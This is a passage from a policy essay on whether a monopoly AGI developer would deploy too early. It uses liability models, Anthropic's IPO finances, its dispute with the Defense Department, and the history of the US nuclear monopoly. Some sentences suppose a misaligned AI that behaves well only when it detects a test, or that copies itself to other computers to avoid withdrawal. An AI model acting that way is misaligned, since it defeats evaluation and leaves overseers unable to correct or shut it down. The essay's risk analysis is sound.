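By testing, the firm gives up a period's profit, but it then pays for damage only if the system is unsafe and the tests miss the fault. Deploying at once is better than testing when

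λ < 1/(1 + [1 − δ(1 − β)]L),

and testing is better than never deploying when

λ < 1/(1 + (1 − β)L).

As the risk rises, the firm goes from releasing the system untested, to testing it, to abandoning it. Higher liability makes the firm start testing, and abandon the project, at lower levels of risk. Better tests make the firm less willing to release the system untested, but more willing to continue a risky project.

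The tests are too poor to be worth the wait when β is below δ/(1 + δ), which is one half if the two periods count equally. The firm then deploys at once if λ is below (1 + δ)/(1 + δ + L) and never deploys otherwise. If a misaligned system behaved well whenever it recognised a test, β would be close to zero, and even a monopolist with plenty of time would not profit from testing.

### When the firm is too ready to deploy

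Society's payoffs have the same form, with 1 + C in place of the firm's profit and D in place of its liability. Dividing them all by 1 + C doesn't change which choice is best, so society should choose as a firm with liability D/(1 + C) would. A firm is too ready to deploy if its liability L is smaller than that, or equivalently if D/L is greater than 1 + C, and too cautious if L is larger.

Suppose that C = 4, D = 100, L = 10, β = 0.6 and δ = 1. The firm keeps a fifth of the benefits but bears only a tenth of the damage, so it is too ready to deploy. The thresholds are:

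| Choice | Firm with liability 10 | Society | Firm with liability 20 | Firm with liability 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deploy untested | Up to 14.3% | Up to 7.7% | Up to 7.7% | Up to 1.6% |
| Test first | 14.3% to 20% | 7.7% to 11.1% | 7.7% to 11.1% | 1.6% to 2.4% |
| Never deploy | Above 20% | Above 11.1% | Above 11.1% | Above 2.4% |

At a risk of 12 per cent, the firm expects to gain 0.56 by deploying at once and 0.40 by testing first, so it releases the system untested even without pressure from competitors. Society would expect to lose 3.2 from that release, and 0.4 even if the firm tested first, so it would be better off if the firm never deployed.

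A liability of 100/5 = 20 closes the gap. A firm that had to pay for all the damage would be too cautious, because it would still keep only a fifth of the benefits. At a risk of 5 per cent, for example, society would expect to gain 4.5 from immediate release, but the firm would abandon the system.

### Why release can pay as an experiment

At a 12 per cent risk, the firm in this example expects to lose 0.32 in the first period, because its expected profit is 0.88 and its expected liability is 1.2. It deploys anyway because release reveals for certain whether the system is safe. If it had only tested, it would still expect to pay 0.12 × 0.4 × 10 = 0.48 in the second period for faults the tests had missed. Avoiding that liability is worth more than the first period's loss. With only one period and no tests, the same firm would not deploy at any risk above 9.1 per cent.

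Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, quote Sam Altman as saying that the only appropriate way to address AI's serious risks is to "ship product and learn". A developer without rivals would still want to learn, and learning from its customers would still be the cheapest way to do so.

Choi and colleagues point out in a footnote that the experiment is worth nothing if the firm cannot withdraw the system afterwards. An unsafe system would then do damage in both periods, and deploying at once would be worth (1 + δ)[(1 − λ) − λL]. With the same numbers, the highest risk at which the firm would release untested falls from 14.3 to 5.9 per cent, and society's limit falls from 7.7 to 3.0 per cent. The firm still accepts about twice as much risk as it should.

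Giving more weight to the future makes a firm more willing to release an untested system if it can withdraw it later, and less willing if it cannot. Suppose the second period counts ten times as much as the first, because the system will be useful for many years. A firm that can withdraw a bad system releases it untested at any risk up to 52 per cent, because early knowledge is so valuable. If the firm cannot withdraw it, the limit is 1.4 per cent. The 52 per cent figure is exaggerated, because a firm that releases late in a two-period model has no time left to notice the harm and withdraw. Even so, a monopolist that thinks mistakes are easy to correct clearly won't wait just because the system will be useful for many years.

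Much therefore depends on whether the developer could actually withdraw the system. A company can switch off a chatbot that gives bad advice, but it might not be able to switch off a misaligned AGI that had copied itself to other computers. If the firm in the example took a 12 per cent risk, wrongly believing it could withdraw the system, its true expected payoff would be a loss of 0.64 instead of a gain of 0.56.

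### How much a developer could pay

Choi and colleagues treat L as a number that the law can set. But the law could not set it high enough for a large disaster, because a company cannot pay more than it owns. Anthropic, which listed its shares in November 2026, was worth about $1.75 trillion at the end of its first day of trading, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic jumps 17% in biggest Wall Street IPO ever*. If courts awarded $10 million for each death, that would cover damages for 175,000 deaths. The company could actually pay less, since most of its value is expected future profits, which would vanish after a disaster on that scale. Its cash and short-term investments at the end of September, $131.8 billion, would cover about 13,000 deaths.

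The ceiling on liability does the most harm when the potential damage is greatest. Suppose D in the worked case were 1,000 instead of 100. The right liability would be 200, but a firm that owned only 20 would still release untested systems at risks of up to 7.7 per cent. Society would be better off without untested releases at risks above 0.8 per cent, and without any release at risks above 1.2 per cent.

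Insurance could raise the limit on what a developer can pay in damages, if insurers would sell it. International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident* reports that Anthropic told investors the damages from a catastrophic incident might be too large to insure. Guerreiro and colleagues mention that large insurers have been trying to exclude AI from ordinary corporate policies. The deposit Tan suggests would also be limited to what the developer could raise.

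Guerreiro and colleagues note that courts may struggle to connect a harm to a particular developer. Liability would work better in this respect against a monopolist, which could hardly blame another developer's system, at least for damage that only the most advanced AI could do. Courts may also have to decide whether a developer can be liable before any disaster happens. Moran (2026) reports in *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* that advocacy groups are suing Anthropic and others for knowingly building models capable of catastrophe.

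L also includes harm that no court could order the developer to pay for, such as its owners' deaths. Suppose a disaster would kill the owners of the firm in the worked case, and they would give up 190 periods' profit to stay alive. L rises from 10 to 200, and they refuse an untested release at any risk above 0.8 per cent. That limit is right if D is 1,000, but much too high if the disaster would also kill everyone else.

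Barnett replies that the owners would share in the benefits as well as the danger. This holds in the model if everyone alive stood to gain and lose equally from AGI, because D/L would then equal 1 + C. But the owners would receive the profit on top of the longer life that everyone shared, which would lead them to release sooner.

### A monopolist keeps more of the benefit

Removing a developer's rivals can also increase the profit from release. Competition holds prices down and leaves most of the benefit with customers, but a monopolist can charge more. Suppose the firm in the worked case raised its price enough to capture the whole benefit of 5. If its liability stayed at 10, it would release without testing at risks up to 45 per cent. Society's limit would still be 7.7 per cent, because a higher price only moves money from customers to the firm.

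The right liability would then be 100, the full damage. This explains why the two groups of economists appear to disagree. Choi and colleagues recommend a liability of D/(1 + C), while Guerreiro and colleagues find that a developer with accurate beliefs should pay for all the harm it does to others. Guerreiro and colleagues assume a monopolist that charges each household the most it is willing to pay, so C is zero. To set the right liability, a regulator would have to know how much of the benefit a sole developer was keeping, and adjust the liability whenever the developer changed its prices.

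According to Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus*, Anthropic in effect put its potential market at $40 trillion, the value of the work that knowledge workers did in 2025. If a sole developer could do all that work and keep a tenth of its value, each month of delay would cost it about $330 billion in revenue. A company with several equal rivals could expect to lose much less from a month's delay if they all waited together.

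High prices may also reduce harm, an effect neither model includes. In both models, all customers value the system equally, so a higher price turns nobody away. But a real monopolist that charged a high price would have fewer customers than competing firms would. If harm grows with the number of users, as it does for fraud or addictive products, the monopolist might cause less of it. This would give little protection against a misaligned AGI, which could do its damage from a single company's computers.

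### When the developer and the regulator disagree

Even when liability is set at the right level, it deters a developer only if the developer expects to pay it. In the worked case, suppose the law sets L at 20 and the regulator believes the risk is 12 per cent. If the developer believes the risk is 5 per cent, it expects to gain 0.9 by releasing at once and 0.55 by testing first, so it immediately releases a system that the regulator thinks nobody should deploy.

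The regulator could stop this developer by raising the liability to about 48. But that liability would also lead a developer that agreed with the regulator's estimates to abandon a system with a 6 per cent risk, which society would want released at once. No liability deters a developer that is certain its system is safe.

Guerreiro and colleagues centre their analysis on this disagreement. They study a single developer, so rivalry doesn't affect their results. The developer chooses how many people may use its system in the first period, then decides whether to sell it to everyone. A larger trial is more likely to reveal how harmful the system is. The developer tends to be more optimistic about the harm than the regulator, who cannot observe the developer's beliefs. Making the developer pay for harm after it happens fails when the two disagree, although it would work perfectly if they agreed.

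The regulator could instead tax the system before release, based on its own forecast of the harm. Guerreiro and colleagues find that this solves the problem only in the second period, when the regulator can tax away all the revenue from a system it considers harmful, so no developer would sell it. In the first period, an optimistic developer expects good news from a trial and therefore wants a larger one than it should, and the regulator cannot correct for optimism it cannot measure. Asking developers about their beliefs would not help if they could lower their taxes by pretending to be pessimists.

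Guerreiro and colleagues therefore recommend direct control. The regulator first decides whether the developer may release the system to everyone or only to a limited number of people. After a limited trial, it uses the results to decide whether to approve a full release or order the developer to withdraw the system. The regulator doesn't need to know what the developer believes, and the rule still works when the developer couldn't pay for the harm. If a release could not be reversed, the regulator would skip the trial and allow the release only if the expected benefits to everyone exceeded the expected harm.

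The paper cites Anthropic's restricted release of its Claude Mythos model in April 2026, which no regulator had ordered, as an example of a limited trial. In the paper's model, a small trial does little harm because harm is proportional to the number of users. That assumption is reasonable for misinformation, but ten users might be enough for a misaligned AGI to begin a catastrophe.

The recommendation also depends on whose estimate of the risk is correct. Guerreiro and colleagues judge the results by the regulator's estimate. If the developer's lower estimate were accurate, direct control would block useful systems, the kind of delay Barnett fears.

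*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Teles, Guerreiro and Rebelo, 2023), an earlier version of the same work, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. It found that neither regulatory approval nor mandatory testing was sufficient. When tests were cheap, combining mandatory tests with liability came close to the best result, even if the developer could not pay for all the harm. The later analysis seems the better guide to a sole developer of AGI, because its leaders might well be confident and it certainly could not pay for the worst damage. Liability could still be useful for smaller harms, because a developer that expected to pay for them would have a reason to test for them.

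### Selling an older model and keeping the best one

The analysis so far assumes that the monopolist earns nothing until it releases its new system, but a real one would probably already be selling older systems. In *Should there be just one western AGI project?*, Davidson and Hadshar find it very unclear whether merging Western AGI projects would be a good idea. The debate over their paper raised the question of what a lone project would sell. A monopolist with a large lead could sell weaker models at a high price and keep the most advanced for itself, because its customers would have no better alternative.

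A monopolist can keep earning from an old model, which greatly reduces the commercial pressure to release the newest system. Suppose the firm in the worked case still earns its profit of 1 from an old model that everyone knows is safe, and a new model would add only 0.3 to the profit and 1.2 to the customers' benefit. If the danger from the new model is the same as before, the firm will release it untested only if the risk is at most 4.8 per cent, instead of 14.3. Society's limit falls to 2.4 per cent, so the firm is still too willing to deploy, but it has much less to lose by waiting. A company with rivals could not rely on income from its old model, because customers would leave as soon as a competitor offered something better.

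A monopolist still has an incentive to sell access to its model. If preparing the model for the public costs $10 million and the monopolist can then earn $100 million from it, the monopolist gains $90 million by selling. Several equal competitors might drive the price down to the cost of running the model and each lose their $10 million, so in this respect a monopolist has more reason to sell. But it may have a better use for the model, such as research on the next one or advice on how to protect its position.

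Keeping the model inside the company improves safety by preventing customers from misusing it, but the danger from a misaligned system remains. It also changes who benefits. Suppose that using the new model for research is worth 1 to the firm in each period, while outsiders get nothing but still face damage of 100 if the system is unsafe. The highest chance of the model being unsafe at which the firm would use it untested is again 14.3 per cent, but society's limit falls to 1.6 per cent. The gap would be smaller if the research later produced something useful for everyone.

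Outsiders would also learn less from internal use than from a public release. Customers who find a fault can complain, sue or warn one another. If a model damages only the company's own work, its managers can keep the fault secret and continue using the model.

Anthropic's plans show how valuable internal use could be. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the company's prospectus, thezvi concludes that Anthropic's core business plan is to have AI improve itself. Anthropic told investors that it would lose to its rivals if it failed to do this. A sole developer would have no rivals to lose to, but faster research would still bring it better products and lower costs.

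### Claims that would outlast the rivals

How long a monopolist could live on revenue from its older models depends on what it owes. Developers have signed huge contracts for computing power, largely to keep up with one another, and those contracts would remain if the rivals disappeared. Anthropic has committed to about $895.4 billion in purchases and leases, with $69.8 billion due within 12 months, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). International Business Times' *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) cites an earlier Reuters report, based on a confidential draft, of at least $518 billion in spending over ten years, about 80 per cent of it payable whether or not Anthropic used the computers.

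If a treaty ended all competing projects tomorrow, Anthropic would need much less computing power to stay ahead, but it would still have to pay for most of what it had ordered. Missing those payments could bankrupt the company, so taking them into account would not be the sunk cost fallacy, which concerns money already spent.

Anthropic could nevertheless afford to wait for some time. With the money from its share sale and a private placement, it would have roughly $237 billion, enough to meet the next year's $69.8 billion in commitments three times over without selling anything. It would also keep selling its existing models. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.96 billion, or about $68 billion a year, which would nearly cover those commitments by itself. The Tech Portal reports an operating loss of only $567 million for that quarter.

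The later payments are a bigger problem. At the third-quarter rate, Anthropic would take about thirteen years to earn $895 billion, even if it had no other costs. It signed these contracts expecting fast growth. A monopolist might get some of that growth by raising the price of its old models, but probably not all of it. The pressure to release would therefore be weak in the first year or two of a delay and become stronger as the larger bills arrived. This roughly fits the delay Shulman predicts, but not a ten-year delay.

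OpenAI would have been less able to delay a release. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* puts its reported 2025 revenue at $13.07 billion and its costs at $34 billion, close to half of which went to Microsoft. A developer in that position needs new money from investors to keep operating, and those investors can refuse to pay for a delay. A monopoly would help, because the developer could charge more and spend less on training, but investors would have to believe it would last.

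Shareholders have a weaker claim than suppliers or lenders because the company doesn't owe them a fixed sum. At Anthropic, outside shareholders also have little control, because the founders hold 50.1 per cent of the votes and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of the seven directors. They can sell their shares but cannot force a release. A falling share price would still hurt the people who decide when to release. The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026) puts the stakes of Dario Amodei and his six co-founders at nearly $150 billion. Employees who hold shares would also lose money, but at a sole developer they could not threaten to leave for a competitor.

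Some shareholders have other reasons to want early deployment. Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic, sell it computing power and resell its models, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* (2026). Chip companies, including Nvidia and AMD, joined the private placement. A long delay would reduce these companies' sales and the value of their shares. But they also own large businesses that an AI disaster could ruin, so they would bear more of the damage than an investor who owned nothing else.

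Debt would make it harder for a developer to wait, because lenders expect payment on fixed dates and gain nothing extra if a careful developer eventually earns a fortune. Anthropic's convertible notes, which are loans that investors can exchange for shares, put little pressure on it, and thezvi thinks readers should treat them as shares already. But The Korea Times reports that Amodei told CNBC he would like to borrow in future, and Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* mentions a reported chip lease of about $36 billion that banks were dividing among lenders. A developer that wanted to be able to pause for a long time would do better to sell shares than to borrow.

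On the day of the listing, Amodei promised that Anthropic would take as long as necessary to be confident that its systems were safe, and would not give in to business pressure. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* quotes him saying that the new money strengthened this resolve. The money makes the promise easier to keep, but thezvi finds that, apart from admitting outside evaluators, the company told investors it would slow down only if the rest of the industry did too. A sole developer would meet that condition automatically, and would then have to choose between a safety delay and the growth its contracts required.

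A state that created a monopoly by law could remove this conflict by taking over the contracts or releasing the company from them. The company could then wait without going bankrupt, but only while the government was willing to pay for computers that were not yet producing what it wanted.

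## What governments and armed forces would still demand

A government that paid a sole developer to wait would also have its own uses for the system, which could include planning wars, searching intercepted messages or running a tax office. Officials want some of these uses only because other countries have AI, but they would want the rest even if every foreign AI project shut down.

### Demand with and without foreign AI

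Some military demand for AI comes from the need to match foreign AI or defend against it. An air force that expects to face AI-guided drones needs defences that react as quickly, and a country under attack by AI hackers needs AI to find its own weak points first. A treaty that really ended foreign projects would remove much of this demand.

But AI is also useful against missiles, ships and soldiers, including those of countries that are not serious competitors in AI, such as Venezuela and Iran. Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* relays an Al Jazeera report that American forces used Anthropic's Claude in the January 2026 operation that captured the Venezuelan leader, Nicolás Maduro. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), citing CNBC, reports that they also used it in the war with Iran.

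War makes it harder to accept a delay in deploying a new AI system, because people are already dying whom the system might save. Suppose it would save 500 of a country's soldiers but carried a 1 in 1,000 chance of a disaster that killed a million people around the world. The expected loss is 1,000 lives, so someone who counted everyone equally would refuse to deploy it. A government that counted only its own citizens, 4 per cent of the victims, would expect to lose 40 lives and save 500, so it would favour deployment.

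Even without a foreign rival, intelligence agencies would also want AGI, because they collect far more messages than their staff can read. They watch terrorists, allies and sometimes their own citizens.

Governments' demand for growth and cheaper public services hardly depends on foreign AI. The American federal government collects roughly a sixth of national output in taxes. If AGI made a $30 trillion economy a tenth larger, the government would collect about $500 billion more a year at the same tax rates. Governments already use AI to provide services. In September 2026, for example, President Trump unveiled America.gov, a chatbot that helps people deal with federal agencies.

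Elections could make politicians even less patient. Suppose a government has a 50 per cent chance of re-election, releasing an AI system would raise this to 55 per cent, and a disaster before the vote would make defeat certain. Releasing the system improves the government's chance of re-election as long as the risk of a disaster before the vote is below about 9 per cent. If only one disaster in ten would happen before the vote, this holds even with a 90 per cent total risk of disaster.

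### The state as customer, regulator or owner

These wishes affect a release date more when the state has more power over the developer. If a government is one customer among thousands, it can offer money for early access, and the developer can turn it down. If the government provides most of the revenue, refusing could bankrupt a developer with large computing bills.

A state that regulates the developer can also forbid or permit a release. Guerreiro and colleagues would let a regulator decide because the developer is likely to be too optimistic about the danger. Their argument is much weaker if the regulator wants the system for itself, since officials who want to use a model may be poor judges of whether it is ready. This conflict of interest is already possible in the United States, where an executive order of June 2026 led to a voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models. ARI's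 *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asks the president to publish the framework and objects to a confidential process that gives the government priority access.

If the state owns the developer, investors no longer press for profits and the project can survive years without revenue. But liability becomes a weaker restraint. American law generally protects the federal government from lawsuits over policy choices left to officials' discretion. People who lived downwind of the government's nuclear tests in Nevada won damages at trial in 1984, but an appeals court overturned the judgment on this ground in 1987. Congress created a compensation fund in 1990, decades after most of the fallout.

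### Anthropic and the Defense Department

The 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the US Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, shows how hard a government may press a developer that refuses some of its demands. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) recounts that American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and that in autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

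Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare, where a mistake could have grave consequences. He also thought AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law did not anticipate. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, called these concerns understandable but said private companies should have no veto over the military. The restrictions were only contract terms. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and could not see what the department asked Claude to do.

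On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. He threatened that if it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk and stop the department's partners from working with it. He also threatened to use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct companies' production for national defence, to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions. The two threats were hard to reconcile, since the first implied that the company was a danger to national security and the second that it was essential to it.

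Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, but gave departments that needed time to replace it up to six months. Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. Hegseth's department completed the formal designation in early March. The day after, its negotiator, Emil Michael, wrote to Amodei that they were "very close" to an agreement.

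Anthropic challenged the government in two courts because the department had relied on two laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled on 27 August that officials had illegally punished the company for its public criticism and denied it a fair process. She added that the department was free to choose another supplier. On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the designation under the second law. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the first law concerns sabotage by an "adversary", while the second covers "any person". Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the dissenting judge thought the second law also required malicious intent.

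For a sole developer, the majority's reasoning matters more than the result. According to Steptoe, the judges agreed that the department could reasonably fear that Claude might refuse to cooperate during an operation and that this would lead to deaths. A government can therefore treat a developer's safety restrictions as a military danger in themselves, which gives companies that want its business a reason to build more obedient systems.

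Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on 13 October. It argued that the ruling gave the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (petition quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Morse, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026), expects the court to grant the rehearing because the full court has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. The second designation stands for now. Michael said on 20 November that the department was not using Claude for war.

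The department wanted to use Claude in ways that Anthropic considered unsafe. Although the two sides never argued about when to release a model, putting an existing model to a new use is also deployment. If Anthropic was right about Claude's reliability, the department was asking for early deployment; otherwise, the restrictions denied soldiers a useful tool.

A government would have more reason to use compulsion against a sole AGI developer than against Anthropic, because it could not easily boycott the only company with AGI. Hegseth could do without Claude because, as he told Anthropic, he had many other suppliers. Anthropic was able to refuse because most of its customers were private. It told the court that the measures could reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, but by the autumn it was taking in about $17 billion a quarter.

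The government's response to Claude Mythos, a model Anthropic released to a limited group in April, supports this. Mythos was unusually good at finding security flaws, and officials discussed working with Anthropic on it within weeks of the ban. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California cites news reports that the National Security Agency and NASA began using it. Officials were willing to make exceptions to their own boycott once Anthropic had something they could not readily get elsewhere.

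### The White House accord

Despite the dispute, Amodei joined Trump and the heads or senior executives of Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI in signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. The accord, which IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* quotes at length, states that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely". Each company promises internal controls on its models, a team to check that those controls work, an outside auditor, and an independent board committee to oversee the process.

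*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary, though the text allows that governments might later turn its steps into law. The accord sets no limit on the speed of development and gives no outsider the power to delay a release. Better audits could reduce mistakes about a system's safety, but they would do less to stop a company or government that knew the risk and wanted to go ahead.

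Trump also opposed a slowdown. On the day of the signing he promised never to "stifle the growth" of a technology that he expected to be bigger than the industrial revolution, according to Mint's *Trump vows to never stifle AI as he gathers with tech executives*. He described AI as a contest with China that would have no second place. 1news.az's *Trump calls for keeping an eye on AI* reports that in October he conceded that AI might become "too super" and needed watching. But in a speech to Asian and Pacific leaders on 19 November he opposed "anything to control or stifle" it and praised the prosperity it was bringing, according to Hindustan Times' *‘AI almost completely good, but won't allow it to be stifled'*.

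These statements mix the two kinds of demand. If China stopped building AI, the contest with it would end but the hope of growth would remain. It is hard to tell how much each matters to Trump, since a politician who wants growth may find it easier to win support by talking about a foreign rival.

Shulman expects that a government with a secure lead would use some of it for safety. Trump, however, treated America's lead as a reason not to cooperate much with China, asking why he would want to do anything when America was ahead. A lead makes a pause easier, but it can also make a government less interested in the agreements that would make a long pause possible. Trump did not think the lead was permanent, so his remarks do not show what he would do without any rival.

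### The American nuclear monopoly

The United States had no nuclear rival from 1945 until the Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949. It did not use those four years to stop building bombs. Declassified figures give the size of its stockpile:

| Year | Bombs | Added since the year before |
|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | – |
| 1946 | 9 | 7 |
| 1947 | 13 | 4 |
| 1948 | 50 | 37 |
| 1949 | 170 | 120 |
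| 1950 | 299 | 129 |

Older unofficial counts are higher, at 110 bombs in 1948 and 235 in 1949, but they also show rapid growth before the Soviet Union had a bomb.

Bomb production was slow at first because many scientists had left the wartime project and the plutonium reactors were wearing out. In 1946 the United States also proposed an international authority to control atomic energy, and offered to give up its bombs once the controls were working. The Soviet Union rejected the terms. In April 1947 President Truman was shocked to learn from officials how few usable bombs he had.

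Military planners wanted more bombs mainly because of the Soviet army. American forces had shrunk from about 12 million people in 1945 to about 1.5 million in 1947, while Western planners credited the Soviet Union with 175 divisions. Many of those divisions were badly under strength, but the planners acted on the figure. Bombs also seemed cheaper than a large army, and Truman was holding down defence spending. The Soviet blockade of West Berlin, which began in June 1948, made war look more likely.

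At the end of 1947 the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, asked for 400 bombs by 1953. New designs tested in 1948 used scarce nuclear material more efficiently and made that number achievable about two years early. The chiefs still asked for a further increase in the spring of 1949, before the Soviet test. A committee of officers had just advised them that an atomic attack would not by itself defeat the Soviet Union, but that nothing else could do such serious damage so quickly.

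This is good evidence that a state can badly want more of a technology that nobody else has. The Soviet army threatened Western Europe even without atomic bombs of its own, and a rival army without AGI might similarly give a state with the only AGI a reason to use it.

But the United States still had a powerful enemy, the Soviet Union, and expected it to get the bomb. In July 1948 the Central Intelligence Agency thought the most likely date was mid-1953 and the earliest was mid-1950. Bombs built in 1948 would still exist after the monopoly ended, so some of the stockpile was preparation for a nuclear rival. Truman told his advisers in July 1949 that America had to be strongest in atomic weapons because it would never obtain international control. The record cannot show how many bombs the United States would have built if a treaty had reliably kept the Soviet Union from building any.

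The Soviet test did increase the pressure. In October 1949 Truman approved the expansion that the chiefs had requested, and in January 1950 he ordered work on the far more powerful hydrogen bomb, against the advice of his main scientific advisers. The stockpile passed 1,000 bombs in 1953, though the Korean War also contributed. Rivalry seems to have greatly increased a demand that was already strong.

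The United States built atomic bombs throughout its monopoly but dropped none in war after Nagasaki, even during the Berlin crisis. In July 1948 Truman refused to give the weapons to the armed forces and kept them in civilian custody. A bomb in storage does nothing until someone decides to use it, whereas a misaligned AGI could do damage while its owner was only testing it or using it for research. A state with an AGI monopoly might therefore be as restrained as Truman was about attacking anyone and still deploy the system too early.

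### The Atomic Energy Commission

The Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian body that kept those weapons, took over the American nuclear programme in January 1947. It made the bombs and owned the reactors. In 1954 Congress allowed private companies to build nuclear power stations and told the commission both to encourage the new industry and to keep it safe.

The two duties soon conflicted. In 1956 a group of companies wanted to build an experimental reactor, Fermi 1, between Detroit and Toledo. The commission's safety advisers reported that there was too little information to be sure it could run there without endangering the public. The commission withheld their report and approved construction two months later. It argued that the companies could settle the safety questions during construction and would need another licence to operate the reactor. The Supreme Court accepted this procedure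 in 1961. Part of the reactor's fuel melted in October 1966, though nobody was hurt.

Separating the two licences was reasonable if the commission would have been willing to refuse the second. But by the time it decided on the second, the companies would have spent the money and the commission would have defended the project for years. AGI developers could face the same difficulty if a government approved an enormous training project before deciding whether the system could be deployed safely.

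Congress also reduced the industry's liability. A 1957 study for the commission estimated that the worst reactor accident might kill 3,400 people and cause $7 billion of property damage. The same year, Congress limited total payments for an accident to $560 million, or 8 per cent of the estimated property damage, and the government was to provide most of the money. In Choi and colleagues' model, a state that wanted the technology had cut L far below D. Without the limit, private companies might not have built the power stations. Whether that would have been a loss depends on how likely such an accident was.

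The commission's staff updated the study in the mid-1960s and found that an accident at a larger reactor could be much worse. The commission did not publish the results until 1973. At public hearings in 1972, some of its own researchers said they doubted that the emergency cooling systems in new reactors would work. Critics concluded that one body could not both promote and police the industry. In 1974 Congress abolished the commission and divided its work between the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses reactors, and a research and development agency.

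The commission's record shows how a regulator can become reluctant to publish evidence against something it is trying to promote. It doesn't isolate the effect of a monopoly, because Britain and the Soviet Union were also building nuclear power stations and American officials did not want to fall behind. Manufacturers and members of Congress were also pressing for faster progress. However, most of those pressures would have existed without a foreign competitor.

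### Why governments also delay

The same nuclear programme also shows that a government can be slow to develop civilian uses. The United States quickly built up the weapons it wanted, but from 1946 to 1954 its laws held companies back by keeping reactors in public hands and much of the science secret. The country's first full-scale nuclear power station opened in December 1957, more than twelve years after Hiroshima.

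Routine vetting and testing also delay military use. Before the dispute, the Defense Department took 18 months to vet Anthropic for top secret work. The median frontier model has held the lead for less than a tenth of that time. Cloud providers and the department also test each new Claude model before approving it for operations. These checks might give outsiders time to find a dangerous fault, but much of the process is meant to prevent spying and leaks rather than to find faults in the model.

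Officials may also fear blame more than they want credit, because people harmed by a system an agency approved can complain, while people a delayed system would have helped may never know. If voters in the election example would hardly notice the benefits, releasing the system might raise the government's chance of winning only from 50 to 50.5 per cent. The government would then refuse to release it if the risk of disaster before the vote exceeded about 1 per cent. Barnett worries about this kind of caution.

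Since nuclear regulation was separated from promotion, critics have said that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission makes reactors slow and expensive to build. In 2024 Congress told it to avoid unnecessarily limiting the benefits of nuclear technology. Separating the regulator from the promoter may reduce the pressure for early deployment but make late deployment more common.

Fear of blame would be a weaker restraint on secret work, because the public could not blame officials for a deployment it didn't know about. War can also weaken legal restraints. In April 2026 the appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the measures against Anthropic while it heard the case. The judges were reluctant to manage how the Department of War obtained vital AI "during an active military conflict", as quoted in Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The court later excused the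 department's failure to give Anthropic the advance notice the law required.

A state with the only AGI could therefore quickly deploy it in its own armed forces and intelligence agencies, even if it waited years to release it to the public. A misaligned system might then already be running on military networks, where few outsiders could examine it.

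## Belief in the mission, sunk costs and momentum inside the organisation

Even if no customer, investor or general wanted an AI system, the people who built it might still want to release it. At a sole developer that has just finished training an AGI, one manager might want to release it because people are dying of diseases it could cure. Another might want to release it because the company has spent $50 billion on it. A third might have no strong opinion but go along with the release because it is planned for June and everyone is working towards that date.

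The first manager votes to launch out of belief in the mission, the second because of sunk costs, and the third because the project already has momentum. These motives are easy to confuse because the vote is the same, but different news would change each manager's mind. The first would lose interest on learning that the system couldn't cure anything. The second would feel less pressure to launch if somebody refunded the $50 billion already spent. The third would be content to wait if the launch date moved to next year.

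### The belief that delay costs lives

Some people who build and fund AI say that delaying it kills people. Amodei told the journalist Alex Kantrowitz in 2025 that it angers him when people call him a doomer who wants to slow things down, since his father "died because of cures that could have happened a few years later". Marc Andreessen, whose firm invests in AI companies, wrote in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives".

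If they are right about the cures, people will die because of delay, and Bostrom tries to weigh those deaths against the risk in his surgery comparison. A developer's delay leads to more deaths when it has no rivals. Suppose an AGI would prevent a million deaths a year, and a company waits a year to release it. If a rival releases an equally good system three months after the company could have released its own, the cures arrive three months late and about 250,000 people die in the meantime. Without a rival, a million people die. A sole developer that believes in its mission therefore has more reason to hurry than one of several competitors.

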